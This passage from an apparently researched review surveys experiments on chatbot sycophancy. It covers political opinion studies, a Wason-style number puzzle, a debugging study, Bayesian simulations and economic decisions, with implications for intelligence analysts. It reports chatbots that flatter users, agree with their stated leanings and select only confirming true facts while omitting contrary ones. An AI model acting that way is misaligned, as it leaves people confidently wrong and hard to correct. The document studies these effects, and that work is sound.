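The experiment's confidence intervals for ratings of the AI and the direction of opinion change extend 0.2 to 0.3 points on either side of the estimate. If the experiment measured changes in confidence about as precisely, it would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of roughly 0.3 to 0.4 points between two personas. Rathje and colleagues found a 4.04-point rise in certainty, which equals about 0.16 points on a five-point scale if their scale ran to 100. The experiment had perhaps one chance in four of detecting an effect of that size.

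The non-significant result is therefore evidence against a large effect of sycophancy on confidence, but it is little evidence for or against a small one. The same participants' ratings of respect and satisfaction differed clearly between personas, and an equally strong effect on confidence would very likely have been detected.

There are also reasons to expect a smaller effect here, even with many more participants. Rathje and colleagues compared a chatbot that supported people with one instructed to question their beliefs. The accuracy-first persona was not instructed to do this, so someone with a sensible case for a four-day week could have met few objections. The baseline was already agreeable. When a user stated an opinion on a disputed question, it gave a matching answer between 72% and 80% of the time across three sets of questions, where 50% would be neutral. Plastic bans and working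 hours are also probably less tied to party loyalty than gun control and abortion.

The two sets of results partly agree. In both, the AI that disagreed more readily left some people less sure of themselves, and people liked it less. In Naveed and Fain's study, opinions also strengthened less often with the accuracy-first persona (19% of discussions) than with the others (26% to 28%), although they report these figures only descriptively. The results differ most clearly on validation. Rathje and colleagues found that a chatbot instructed to validate people raised their certainty, while Naveed and Fain's sycophantic personas had no detectable effect beyond that of an ordinary model.

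### Whether talking raises confidence by itself

Confidence rose by an average of 0.38 points, nearly a tenth of the distance from "not at all confident" to "extremely confident". People who talked to the accuracy-first persona probably became more confident on average too, even though more of them lost confidence than in the other groups. If that persona had left average confidence unchanged, the other three would have had to raise it by about 0.5 points on average to produce the overall figure, and the experiment would very likely have detected a gap that wide.

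The procedure itself may have encouraged this. Software rejected bare statements such as "I agree" before they reached the AI, so participants had to give at least a brief reason or ask a question. The instructions also asked them to explain where they stood before they finished. Giving reasons and then stating a position could make people surer of it, whatever the AI replies. Participants may also have learned something, or felt that their rating should rise after a discussion. Naveed and Fain did not include a control group that skipped the chat, so they could not separate these explanations from the effect of the AI.

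Still, talking does not always raise confidence. Rathje and colleagues found that people who discussed politics with the challenging chatbot became less certain. Talking a view through may well raise confidence, but by less than a determined opponent lowers it. To measure the effect of talking alone, researchers would need a group that writes down its reasons and gets no reply. Neither experiment had one, although the no-chat control that Conlon and Schwardmann used for economic decisions comes closer.

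## Problems with a right answer: rule discovery and debugging

The political experiments could show that people became surer of their opinions, but not that those opinions were wrong. In February 2026, Batista and Griffiths published an experiment that used a number puzzle with one correct solution. Most participants who used an ordinary chatbot ended up confident in a wrong answer, as did most who used a chatbot instructed to confirm their guesses. The puzzle is a variant of one from 1960 that shows how someone can collect only true evidence and still reach a wrong conclusion.

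### Wason's number puzzle

Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2-4-6 fitted a simple rule and asked them to find it. The students wrote down their own sets of three numbers, with a reason for choosing each set, and Wason said whether each one fitted. They could try as many sets as they liked, and Wason asked them to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident.

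The rule was "three numbers in increasing order". Most students started with something narrower, such as "numbers that go up by two", and tried sets like 8-10-12. Wason said yes each time, but he would have said yes under either rule, so they could not tell from his answers which was right. Only six students got the rule right at their first announcement, after trying eight sets on average, many of which broke the rule they had in mind. The 22 whose first announcement was wrong had tried fewer than four on average, and most of those sets fitted their guess. Before giving up after 45 minutes, one of them went on to announce the same rule in two different wordings, first that the middle number was the average of the other two, and then that the gap between the first two numbers, added to the second, gave the third.

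Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, show that positive testing, the usual strategy, works or fails depending on how the guess relates to the true rule. If a student guesses "goes up by two" and the true rule is "increasing", as Wason's was, every set that fits her guess gets a yes, and only a set that breaks it, such as 2-4-7, can expose the error. But if the true rule is "three even numbers", she will discover her mistake when she tries 1-3-5, which fits her guess but gets a no.

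Wason also told his students when they had announced a wrong rule, and 21 of the 29 eventually found the right one. People seldom have this safeguard elsewhere. Wason remarked that in real life there is no such authority to correct them, so they have only the evidence to go on.

### How true examples can mislead a rational person

Wason's students chose their own evidence. Batista and Griffiths built a mathematical model of what happens when an AI chooses it. In the model, a person sees some initial data, such as 2-4-6, forms a hypothesis, h\*, and tells the AI what it is. The AI then supplies a new example, d. An honest AI ignores the hypothesis and draws the example from whatever process really produces the numbers, written p(d|true process). A sycophantic AI draws it from the examples that would turn up if the hypothesis were true, written p(d|h\*). In both cases the person updates by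 Bayes' rule, multiplying their belief in each hypothesis by the probability of the example under that hypothesis:

p(h|d) ∝ p(d|h) × p(h)

This procedure leads to the true rule if the examples are unbiased and the person considers that rule among their hypotheses. But if the AI picked the examples to fit the person's hypothesis, h\*, the person wrongly counts them as independent evidence for it.

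Suppose the true rule allows 100 equally likely triples, and the person's narrower rule allows only 10 of them. The person starts at even odds between the two rules. A triple that fits both has a probability of 1 in 10 under the narrow rule and 1 in 100 under the true one, so seeing it multiplies the odds in favour of the narrow rule by 10. After two such triples, the odds are 100 to 1, and the person is 99% sure of the wrong rule. If the two triples had been drawn at random from the 100, both would have fit the narrow rule only 1% of the time (one tenth of one tenth). In the other 99% of cases, at least one would have shown that the narrow rule was wrong.

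Batista and Griffiths also prove that, averaged over many such people, sycophantic examples do not change belief at all. The same numbers show why. Take 100 people who start at even odds, so that 50 name the narrow rule and 50 name the true one, and give each of them one example drawn from the rule they named:

- All 50 who named the narrow rule see a triple that fits it, and their belief in it rises to 10 in 11, or about 91%.
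- Of the 50 who named the true rule, 45 see a triple that breaks the narrow rule, so their belief in the narrow rule falls to zero. The other 5 happen to see one that fits both rules, and they also move to 91% for the narrow rule.

Average belief in the narrow rule is therefore (55 × 10/11) / 100 = 50%, the same as at the start. Everyone has become more certain, but the group's average belief is no closer to the truth. If all 100 people had received an honest draw, about 10 would have seen a triple that fitted the narrow rule, and average belief in it would have dropped to about 9%.

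The result assumes that the person states a hypothesis with a probability that matches their belief in it, and that the AI takes every example from that hypothesis. It also assumes that the person, unaware of this, treats each example as a random draw from the true process. The result depends mostly on this last assumption. Someone who knew that the AI always matched their guess would learn nothing from a matching triple and would stay at 50%. Since the result doesn't require the person to be biased, training people to resist their own confirmation bias might not protect them.

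### Five versions of a chatbot

Batista and Griffiths recruited 557 members of an online research panel to see whether people behave like this. Each participant saw the sequence 2-4-6, typed in a guess at the rule and rated how likely it was to be correct. A chatbot based on GPT-5.1 then showed them a new sequence, and they guessed and rated again, for three rounds in all. The true rule was that all three numbers must be even.

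Participants could not propose their own numbers, so their choice of tests could not produce the bias that Wason had found. Someone who thought the numbers went up by two, for example, could not test 1-3-5. What participants learned depended on the sequences the chatbot supplied, which Batista and Griffiths varied between five groups. The table gives the share of each group that found the rule and the group's average change in confidence, on a 0-to-100 scale, between the first and third rounds.

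| Chatbot | What it did | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-confirming | Picked even-number sequences that fitted the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Default GPT | Ran the task with no instructions on choosing sequences | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| Agreeable | Praised the participant's thinking, with no instructions on choosing sequences | 11.8% | plotted, not stated |
| Rule-disconfirming | Picked even-number sequences that broke the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
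| Random | Used a fixed list of random even-number sequences | 29.5% | −56.8 |

The random sequences correspond to the honest draws in the model. People who saw them found the rule five times as often as people who used the default chatbot, a difference of 23.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 13.2 to 34.0). More people dropped out of the random group than out of any other (16.1% gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% in the confirming group), perhaps because the sequences confused them. Even if everyone who dropped out is counted as failing, about a quarter of the group found the rule.

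The study's design partly explains the confirming group's low score. Its participants saw only sequences that fit their guess, so they had no evidence that "increasing by two" wasn't part of the rule, yet a coder (another AI model) marked "even numbers increasing by two" as wrong. The default chatbot's result is more informative because it produced much the same outcome without instructions to confirm anything.

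Batista and Griffiths call the two chatbots' effects indistinguishable and back this with an equivalence test, which checks whether a difference is smaller than a chosen margin. They set the margin at half a standard deviation, or 11.9 percentage points for discovery and 11.3 points for confidence. The test rules out large differences, but these margins are wide for such small numbers. A group with a true discovery rate of 17% would count as equivalent to one with 5.9%, and a group with no rise in confidence would count as equivalent to one with a rise of 5.4 points. The researchers could get a sharper answer by counting how many of the default chatbot's sequences fitted the guess the participant had just typed, but the evidence they report is the similarity of the results.

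The default chatbot raised confidence by only about 5 points. This was about a quarter of the standard deviation of people's changes (d = 0.24), so many participants moved up or down by much more than the average. The experiment had no group that rated the same guess three times without seeing new sequences, so some of the rise might have happened anyway. Most of the gap between the default and random groups comes from the drop in the random group, where seeing random examples cut confidence by 57 points.

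The default group's confidence rose slightly, but it matters more that it didn't fall, because most people were far too confident to begin with. Ratings cannot go below zero, so the random group must have started at an average of at least 56.8. If the default group started at about the same level, which is likely because people were assigned at random, it finished above 60, though only 5.9% of its members had the right answer. The default chatbot barely added to their overconfidence, but it showed them little that would have corrected it.

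People who used the agreeable chatbot, which was told to make them feel intelligent, did no worse at discovering the rule than people who used the default one. Praise alone therefore did not seem to make the problem worse. This fits the political experiment, in which one-sided facts shifted attitudes but validation alone did not.

The disconfirming chatbot helped surprisingly little. Its participants found the rule half as often as those who saw random sequences, and their success rate did not differ significantly from the confirming group's (p = 0.143). One likely reason is that a sequence can refute one guess and still suggest another wrong one. Someone who believes that the numbers go up by two might next see 2-8-14, which refutes that guess but suggests that they go up in equal steps. A random set of even numbers is more likely to rule out several patterns at once. The disconfirming chatbot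 also chose its examples based on the user's hypothesis, so its sample was no more representative than the confirming chatbot's. An adviser that always argues against a person's view may lower their confidence without showing them what is true.

Participants took a median of 5.4 minutes to finish the study and received $1.10. They had no attachment to a theory about even numbers and no stake in the answer. Batista and Griffiths say the effect could be weaker on subjects where people hold firm prior beliefs, or stronger where developers have trained models to avoid giving offence.

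### Why an ordinary chatbot picks confirming examples

Batista and Griffiths suggest several reasons for the default chatbot's behaviour. It may treat a stated guess as a request to verify it, it may have learned in training that agreement earns approval, or it may be continuing the conversation in the most coherent way.

Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, had 11 language models guess hidden rules by proposing triples, as Wason's students did. The models had no user's theory to agree with, but they still mostly proposed triples that fitted their own current guess. The models that did this least tended to find the rule most often. Even a chatbot with no tendency to flatter might therefore supply confirming examples, with the same result for the user, if it adopted the user's guess as its working hypothesis.

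Instructions can reduce this tendency. Jhaveri and colleagues borrowed two methods from research on people. In the first, they told the model to take a property of its last triple and construct a triple with the opposite property. In the second, they asked it to find two rules at once, one for triples labelled "DAX" and one for all others, labelled "MED", so that testing the MED rule also meant trying to disprove the DAX rule. Klayman and Ha report that these labels had greatly improved people's success at Wason's original puzzle. Among the six models that wrote out their reasoning before answering, the two methods raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%. The models are no longer recent, and the experiment did not test whether a chatbot with such instructions would help a person who consults it.

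### Debugging with a sycophantic assistant

The number puzzle isolates one mechanism but bears little resemblance to work. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) gave 24 undergraduates a more realistic task, repairing faulty machine-learning programs. The students knew the basics of machine learning but were not experts. Each had 10 to 15 minutes per program to work on two programs, one designed to identify people with high incomes and the other to grade wine. Each program contained four planted errors. Students used a more sycophantic chatbot for one program and a less sycophantic chatbot for the other, with the order and pairing balanced across the group.

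Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1. A separate model with access to the solutions first listed the misconceptions in the student's message and gave the list to the chatbot. The less sycophantic chatbot had no further instructions and tended to correct the misconceptions, while the more sycophantic one had instructions to support the student's view. Bo and colleagues compared the two beforehand on 80 questions that contained a misconception. An AI judge rated the less sycophantic chatbot more accurate on 68% of these questions and the more sycophantic one more accurate on 23%. On open questions without a misconception, the two did not differ significantly in accuracy.

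The researchers scored each repaired program on data it had not seen, using the F1 score, which combines the share of true cases a program finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct. On a scale where 0% is the untouched program and 100% is one with all four errors fixed, students averaged 49% with the less sycophantic chatbot and 5% with the more sycophantic one, which is not significantly different from no improvement. With only 24 students, the size of the gap is uncertain. The published statistics imply a 95% confidence interval from about 17 to 72 points, but even the lower end would matter in practice.

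Students relied on the two chatbots to a similar degree and asked both a similar share of mistaken questions, but the advice they received differed. With the more sycophantic chatbot, they spent 47% of their working time in what the researchers classed as over-reliance, compared with 3% with the other. The researchers' definition of over-reliance required a mistaken question, a reply that confirmed it and an unhelpful change to the code. A chatbot that corrects mistakes rarely gives such replies, so the definition made a large gap almost inevitable, a problem the improvement scores do not have.

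One student asked the more sycophantic chatbot a question based on a misconception and received code unrelated to the real fault. The student then spent several exchanges trying to get that code to run, and said afterwards, "when I don't know, I just follow the chatbot". Students could check the program's scores at any time, which gave them evidence independent of the chatbot. That didn't help this student, who took the chatbot's agreement as a sign of being on the right track. Correction also failed with another student, who dismissed the less sycophantic chatbot's accurate warning and later judged the chatbot unreliable because of it.

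Before and after using each chatbot, students rated 12 statements about the program from −100 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true). The less sycophantic chatbot moved their wrong beliefs significantly towards the truth, while the more sycophantic one did not move them significantly in either direction. This shows that the students' misconceptions persisted, which is a weaker result than the reinforcement Bo and colleagues describe. The number of statements students got right did not differ significantly between the chatbots, so the difference was in how strongly they held correct and incorrect views. Students who often used AI were less affected by sycophancy on this measure, though this comparison splits only 24 students into smaller groups.

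### How many people noticed

In interviews afterwards, 7 of the 24 students described a difference between the chatbots related to sycophancy, such as one agreeing more or offering fewer alternatives. Another 5 noticed other differences, such as formatting or depth of explanation, and the remaining 12 noticed none. One student blamed their poor results with the more sycophantic chatbot on their own uninformed questions.

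Their ratings suggest that they were partly aware of the difference. They rated the two chatbots about equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable, but rated the less sycophantic one higher for suggesting alternative ideas and thought they had improved the program more with it. Many seem to have sensed that one session went better without connecting this to how much the chatbot agreed with them. Nobody had told them the chatbots differed, and they spent only about 15 minutes with each, so Bo and colleagues think more people might notice with longer use.

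The experiment probably exaggerates the effect of everyday sycophancy, as the researchers acknowledge. The less sycophantic chatbot received a list of the user's errors from a model that had seen the answers, so it was better at correcting people than most assistants would be. The researchers also urged students to begin with their own theories, because in pilot sessions both chatbots behaved alike when someone just asked what was wrong with the code. Asking for a diagnosis before offering one may therefore be an easy precaution. The study also had no control condition without a chatbot, so it cannot show how much of the 49% improvement students would have managed alone.

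### Why selected truths are harder to catch than false statements

The sycophantic debugging assistant often gave wrong advice, which a student could in principle have caught by looking it up or running the program. In the number puzzle, every sequence the confirming chatbot showed obeyed the true rule, so checking them one by one would have revealed nothing wrong. The problem was the sequences it left out. A participant could notice this omission only by knowing how the chatbot chose its examples or what else it could have shown. Bhattacharjee and colleagues list omission as a form of sycophancy separate from explicit agreement. They describe it as the model leaving out relevant concerns or alternatives because they would be uncomfortable to raise.

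Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, explored the difference in computer simulations, without human participants. A simulated user starts out considering a claim equally likely to be true or false. In each round she states an opinion, and the chatbot has two facts to choose from, each with a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth and a 40% chance of pointing away from it. An impartial chatbot reports one of the two at random. A fabricating sycophant reports whatever supports her opinion, whether or not it is true. A factual sycophant can report only what is true, but picks the fact that best supports her opinion.

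When a user keeps stating a false opinion, the impartial chatbot supports her in 40% of its replies. The fabricating one supports her in all of them, which should arouse suspicion. The factual sycophant can support her whenever at least one of the two facts does, which happens 64% of the time (1 − 0.6 × 0.6). That is close to the 60% support the impartial chatbot would give her if her opinion were true. The factual sycophant thus makes a false belief look about as well supported as a true one, while still reporting enough unwelcome facts to seem fair.

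Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of up to 100 rounds for each setting and counted how many users became at least 99% sure of the falsehood. Half of the users became that sure when the chatbot always fabricated. Fewer did when the chatbot was restricted to true facts, but still more than with an impartial chatbot, even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic.

The simulations also included users who knew the chatbot might be sycophantic and tried to estimate how often it was. This knowledge helped them considerably. When the chatbot fabricated facts, these users did best if it was sycophantic most of the time, because they soon learned to ignore it. With a chatbot that only selected true facts, their risk of going wrong kept rising with the amount of sycophancy and was higher than with the fabricating chatbot. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selection is harder to detect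 statistically than fabrication. In the simulation, this is partly because the chatbot had only two facts to choose from. With ten, it could find a supporting fact more than 99% of the time, and its agreement would be nearly as easy to notice as the fabricating chatbot's.

Real people, unlike the simulated users, can consult another source or ask the chatbot for the facts it left out. But they are much worse at statistics than the simulated users, and most of the students in the debugging study missed sycophancy that involved plain errors. Neither human experiment directly compared selected truths with falsehoods, so the claim that selected truths are harder to catch rests on logic and simulation.

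So checking each fact is not enough. The analyst watching the two brigades could confirm that they make the trip every autumn and that their bridging equipment is still at home, without learning that a field hospital has moved up behind them. To do the equivalent of trying 2-4-7, she would ask what she should expect to see if an attack were coming, and then look for it.

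## Thirty economic decisions

Conlon and Schwardmann provide the strongest evidence against the idea that agreeable chatbots push people further into their existing views. People who talked to an ordinary chatbot heard more arguments for their own side than against it, yet they made less extreme choices than people who didn't talk to one. The studies of quarrels, debugging and the number puzzle had no group that decided without an AI, so they could not have shown this difference.

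### The experiment

In March 2026, Conlon and Schwardmann recruited 1,510 US adults. The participants closely matched the population on gender and race but were somewhat younger and much more likely to have a degree. Each person made ten decisions, drawn at random from a set of thirty. The researchers took the thirty tasks from earlier work by Enke and colleagues so that they could not pick tasks that suited a particular result. Seven of the tasks have a correct answer, such as working out a tax bill. In the others, such as choosing how much to invest in shares, the best choice depends on the person's preferences. Most tasks involved real money, because the researchers carried out one randomly chosen decision for each participant.

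Participants read about the task, answered two comprehension questions and clicked on the option they were leaning towards. They then made their decision, either straight away or after talking to a baseline chatbot or a more sycophantic one. Everyone went through all three conditions across their ten tasks.

Both chatbots had instructions to be friendly and brief, and the more sycophantic one also had instructions to help participants feel confident in their leaning and their reasons. About half the conversations with each chatbot used GPT-4o and the rest used GPT-5.2. A ready-made opening message described the task and the participant's leaning. Participants edited this message only 14% of the time, so the chatbot nearly always received their leaning. The conversations lasted three minutes on average.

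### How they measured polarization

In one task, participants have $3 and decide how much to send to a stranger. Whatever they send doubles but has a 10% chance of getting lost on the way. Suppose that, without a chat, people leaning towards "send little or nothing" send $0.80 on average and those leaning towards "send a substantial amount" send $1.80. (These averages are invented.) Conlon and Schwardmann call the $1.00 gap between the two groups "polarization".

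If the averages after a chat are $0.90 and $1.70, the gap has shrunk to $0.80 and the chat has depolarized choices by $0.20. If they are $0.70 and $1.90, it has polarized them by the same amount. To combine tasks measured in dollars, hours and percentages, the researchers divide each result by the standard deviation of choices in the no-chat group. The change in polarization is then

Δ = β₁ − β₂

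where β₁ is the chat's effect on the average choice of people leaning towards the higher option, and β₂ is its effect on those leaning towards the lower one. With a standard deviation of $1.00, the first example gives −0.10 − 0.10 = −0.20.

The actual figures for the baseline chatbot were close to this. It lowered choices by 0.11 standard deviations among people leaning up and raised them by 0.10 among people leaning down. This shrank the gap between the two groups by 0.216 standard deviations (calculated before rounding), or about a fifth of its size without a chat.

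The measure compares group averages, so the gap could shrink because many people moved a little or because a few changed sides. A smaller gap also does not necessarily mean better decisions.

### A sycophantic chatbot that moderated choices

The baseline chatbot was sycophantic. The researchers listed 201 considerations that might come up in the thirty tasks and had another AI model mark which ones the chatbot raised. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised favoured the user's initial leaning. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise a consideration if it supported the user's leaning than if it opposed it. Four research assistants checked a sample of the conversations, and the AI model's marks matched theirs 79% of the time, slightly more often than the assistants' marks matched one another's.

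The other 38% of considerations gave people reasons to reconsider. One participant was leaning towards taking many counting jobs at 25 cents each. The baseline chatbot agreed that this would earn more money, but warned that repetitive work often feels longer than expected and estimated that 20 jobs would take 20 to 40 minutes. The participant settled on 10 jobs.

The estimate was negative, consistent with depolarization, in 25 of the 30 tasks, and at least marginally significant in 10 of those. The chatbot seemed to polarize choices in only one task, deciding how much to pay for two bags of coffee (p = 0.054).

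Three tasks with only two possible answers account for a good part of the average effect. Someone leaning towards "cooperate" can stay there or switch to "defect", but cannot cooperate even more. Any change of mind therefore counts as depolarization, even if it is random. When the researchers replaced these choices with ratings of how certain people were, the overall effect fell from 0.22 to 0.14 standard deviations but remained clearly different from zero.

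Conlon and Schwardmann also report that depolarization occurs across moral and non-moral tasks, strategic and non-strategic tasks, and other categories. However, their estimates show only that the effect did not differ significantly between these categories, which is weaker than showing that it occurred in each one. For moral tasks alone, the effect was −0.07 with a standard error of 0.07, so there may have been no depolarization. The estimates for strategic tasks and for tasks involving risk were also too imprecise to rule this out.

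Most researchers would not have predicted the overall result. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 of them, from economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, how chatting with a sycophantic chatbot would affect choices. While 82.3% expected the chat to polarize choices, only 10.0% expected depolarization as large as the experiment found. The survey's public listing, *AI sycophancy and decision-making* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), gives a closing date of 15 April, about a month before the paper's date. Being surprising doesn't make the result more likely to be true, but the survey is evidence against the suspicion that Conlon and Schwardmann chose tasks in which nobody expected sycophancy to matter.

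### More sycophancy, more confidence

The more sycophantic chatbot raised the share of supporting considerations to 77%. When one participant was leaning towards taking on only a few counting jobs, it told them that this was sensible and that they should trust their instinct. The participant then chose four jobs.

The table compares each chatbot with no chat, in standard deviations. The figures adjust for differences between tasks and between people, so the first is −0.21 instead of the −0.22 the researchers report as their main result. The brackets show 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

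| Change compared with no chat | Baseline chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Polarization of choices | −0.21 (−0.28 to −0.14) | −0.04 (−0.11 to 0.04) |
| Polarization of confidence in the initial leaning | −0.05 (−0.13 to 0.02) | +0.12 (0.04 to 0.19) |
| Size of errors, objective tasks | −0.12 (−0.22 to −0.03) | −0.04 (−0.14 to 0.05) |
| Certainty about the final choice, objective tasks | +0.14 (0.05 to 0.23) | +0.17 (0.08 to 0.26) |
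| Certainty about the final choice, subjective tasks | +0.12 (0.08 to 0.16) | +0.19 (0.15 to 0.23) |

Sycophancy affected participants' choices. The extra instruction removed most of the depolarization, but it did not make choices more polarized than they were without a chat (p = 0.34). The confidence interval rules out all but a very small average polarizing effect.

The average combines different results for the two models. With GPT-4o, the extra instruction weakened depolarization from 0.18 to 0.09 standard deviations. With GPT-5.2, it changed depolarization of 0.24 into a slight, non-significant polarization of 0.03. The more sycophantic versions of the two models differed significantly (p = 0.015). The newer model seems to have been the better adviser by default and to have changed more with the instruction, but the researchers did not directly test whether the instruction's effect differed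 between models.

The results for confidence are less reassuring. The more sycophantic chatbot drove the two groups' ratings of certainty apart by 0.12 standard deviations, even though their choices were no further apart than without a chat. In the $3 task, for example, participants decided how much to send and then rated how certain they were that the right amount was above $1.50 rather than below it, or the reverse. Such ratings show how strongly people believed in the side they had initially leaned towards.

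Both chatbots also made people more certain of their final choice. The baseline chatbot reduced errors on objective tasks by 0.12 standard deviations, so confidence and accuracy both rose on average. This does not establish that people were well calibrated, because a standard deviation of certainty cannot be compared directly with a standard deviation of error.

With the more sycophantic chatbot, people became at least as certain as with the other one, but their accuracy may have improved less. This difference in accuracy is doubtful (p = 0.09 with the table's adjustments and 0.54 without them). If it is real, people had less reason for their extra confidence.

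Conlon and Schwardmann take the rise in certainty as evidence that people found the baseline chatbot informative, and even that it improved their subjective decisions. Their own results cast doubt on the claim that decisions improved. In subjective tasks, the more sycophantic chatbot raised certainty more than the baseline did, while giving people more one-sided considerations. Encouragement alone may therefore have produced some of the increase in certainty.

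### Information as a counterweight

Conlon and Schwardmann think the baseline chatbot moderated choices because it also told people things they had overlooked. New information can outweigh a larger amount of agreement. Suppose a woman is 70% sure of something and has already taken two supporting facts into account. A chatbot repeats both and adds a third fact she had missed, which is 1.5 times as likely to be true if she is wrong as if she is right. Two of the three facts support her, but only the third is new, so her confidence should fall to about 61% (her odds go from 7:3 to 7:4.5).

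Several results fit this explanation. The share of supporting considerations was a better predictor of how far choices moved than the chatbot's flattery was, as expected if the content of the advice mattered more than its tone. People who had made a mistake on the comprehension questions, and so probably had more to learn, depolarized almost twice as much as those who had not (0.36 against 0.19 standard deviations), although the difference was not statistically significant. Accuracy on objective tasks also rose, which suggests that people learned something.

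The more sycophantic chatbot depolarized choices less. This is evidence against another explanation, that people moved away from their initial leaning mainly because obvious flattery made them suspicious. If that were so, the more sycophantic chatbot should have depolarized choices more.

Extra time to think is harder to rule out as an explanation. People in the no-chat group went straight to their decision, while the others first spent about three minutes discussing it. Depolarization was no greater in tasks where people took longer, but this comparison is a weak test because all the conversations were of similar length. Like the political experiments, this one had no group that wrote down its reasons without getting a reply.

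Research on persuasion supports the idea that information persuades people. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) counted the checkable factual claims in 91,000 conversations in which an AI tried to change someone's political views. Argument styles with more claims also tended to persuade more, with an average correlation of 0.76, although the uncertainty interval runs from 0.05 to 0.99. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) links much of AI's advantage over human persuaders to the number of claims it can fit into a conversation.

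These studies measured how far people moved, but not whether they moved closer to the truth. Information counteracts sycophancy only if some of it goes against the user's leaning. In the number puzzle, for example, people who used the default chatbot rarely found the rule, even though it gave them many true examples.

A forecasting experiment offers better evidence that imperfect advice can improve judgment. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024), 991 people answered six forecasting questions with help from an AI assistant. One assistant gave high-quality advice, while another was designed to be overconfident and neglect base rates (how often similar events happen in general). Both improved accuracy by 24% to 28% compared with a control group whose weaker model gave no specific forecasting advice. Without one question that had extreme results, the high-quality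 assistant improved accuracy by 41% and the flawed one by 29%.

Forecasting is closer to intelligence assessment than most of the thirty economic tasks are. But the flawed assistant was not sycophantic. Its errors did not depend on what the user already believed, so they would not have reinforced each person's own mistakes. The experiment shows that people can benefit from bad advice, but it does not show that they can benefit from advice that agrees with them.

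### Other models and what users wanted

To check whether other chatbots are more sycophantic than the experiment's baseline, Conlon and Schwardmann sent 60 standard opening messages, one for each leaning in each task, to 54 other models from eight companies. All of them gave more considerations supporting the user's leaning than opposing it. About 65% were less sycophantic than the baseline, and none was as sycophantic as the deliberately agreeable version. The comparison covers only first replies, so it could not detect models that become more agreeable later in a conversation.

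Since 2024, newer models have shown only a small, non-significant rise in sycophancy (p = 0.136). Other measures give different trends, but none shows a steady increase. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) tested whether 106 models agreed more readily when a question ended in a leading tag. Within model families, newer models tended to be less swayed by the tag. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) reports average sycophancy scores for three generations of Google's Gemini of 1.43, then 1.83, then 1.48. A model that resists leading questions may still select one-sided considerations, so a good score on one test does not guarantee a good score on another.

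Participants in the economic experiment did not prefer the more sycophantic chatbot, so their ratings give developers no reason to make chatbots more sycophantic. They rated it 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable than the baseline on five-point scales. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want to use it again, a marginally significant difference. The underlying model mattered more, as people who had used GPT-5.2 were over 5 percentage points more likely to want the same chatbot again than people who had used GPT-4o.

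Naveed and Fain tested whether users would accept a chatbot that was less sycophantic than the baseline, which the experiment did not do. Their participants rated the accuracy-first persona lower than the baseline. Their tests also suggest why extra flattery adds so little. When a user said they really liked a piece of work, the baseline's feedback became more positive in about 95% of the cases where it changed in either direction, so the sycophantic personas had almost no room to raise that share.

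People also did not seek out advice where it would polarize them most. They were more likely to want a chat for tasks that were complex or had a correct answer, and less likely to want one for moral tasks. People who used AI at least once a week depolarized more than those who used it less (0.26 against 0.10 standard deviations, p = 0.02). Frequent users may be better at getting useful information from a chatbot, but they may also differ in other ways, such as education or interest in the tasks.

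### Would it hold for an intelligence assessment?

In a discussion paper for the Centre for Economic Policy Research, Conlon and Schwardmann say they expect sycophancy could do more damage where people's identity or ego is involved than it did in their tasks. Intelligence work can differ from those tasks in this and several other ways, but none of the differences below has been tested directly.

Participants spent a few minutes on each decision and then moved on, whereas an analyst may spend weeks assessing an army's intentions and return to the chatbot after every new report. Depolarization was no weaker in the last five tasks than in the first five, but each task covered a new topic, so the results don't show what happens when a chatbot repeatedly supports the same view. They are more relevant to quick judgments, such as an initial assessment of an incident.

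The participants also had little invested in their leanings, which they had expressed with a single click just after reading about the task. An analyst who has already briefed a commander that the two brigades are on exercise would have to admit a mistake to change her mind, so she might dismiss a counterargument that a participant would have accepted. An analyst who has only just received the question is in a position more like the participants'.

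The procedure encouraged people to listen by requiring them to stay in the conversation for at least two and a half minutes and offering a small bonus for engaging with it. An analyst with a deadline could stop reading as soon as the chatbot agreed with her, before it raised any opposing points.

The chatbot's usefulness depends on the question. In the experiment, it had only what participants wrote to it, but general knowledge and arithmetic were often enough. One task asked participants which of two bags a red marble had come from. One bag held 60% red marbles and the other 40%, with the rest blue, and the mostly blue bag was twice as likely to be chosen. The odds for the mostly red bag are 1 to 2 multiplied by 60/40, which is 3 to 4, or a probability of about 43%. A chatbot can do this calculation for anyone who supplies the numbers. An analyst often can't supply them, because nobody knows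 exactly how much more likely a movement of brigades is before an attack than before an exercise.

A chatbot could still help her with general knowledge, such as how armies usually prepare for an attack or how often exercises have served as cover for one. It can't mention a secret report it has never received. If she tells it about the yearly exercise and the missing bridging equipment but leaves out the field hospital, it can't cite the hospital as evidence against her view. At best it can ask whether any medical units have moved.

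The chatbot can tell her that her reasoning is sound once she reveals which way she is leaning, but it can moderate her view only by offering a fact or a question that she has not considered. On subjects where most of the important evidence is secret, the moderating effect is therefore likely to be weaker than in the experiment, while the boost to her confidence could be just as large.

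## Trained professionals and a national-security identification task

The economic experiment tested members of the public, and the students whom a sycophantic chatbot misled while debugging were novices. An analyst is trained to weigh evidence, which might help her notice when an AI's agreement is not evidence that she is right. Several experiments with doctors, psychologists and pathologists offer evidence on whether training helps. So does *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024), which gave about 9,000 adults an aircraft-identification task.

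None of these studies tested sycophancy, because the AI's advice did not depend on what the person thought. The advice matched some first judgments and contradicted others, so the studies measure how people respond to advice that happens to match their own judgment, not how they are affected by an AI that adapts to them.

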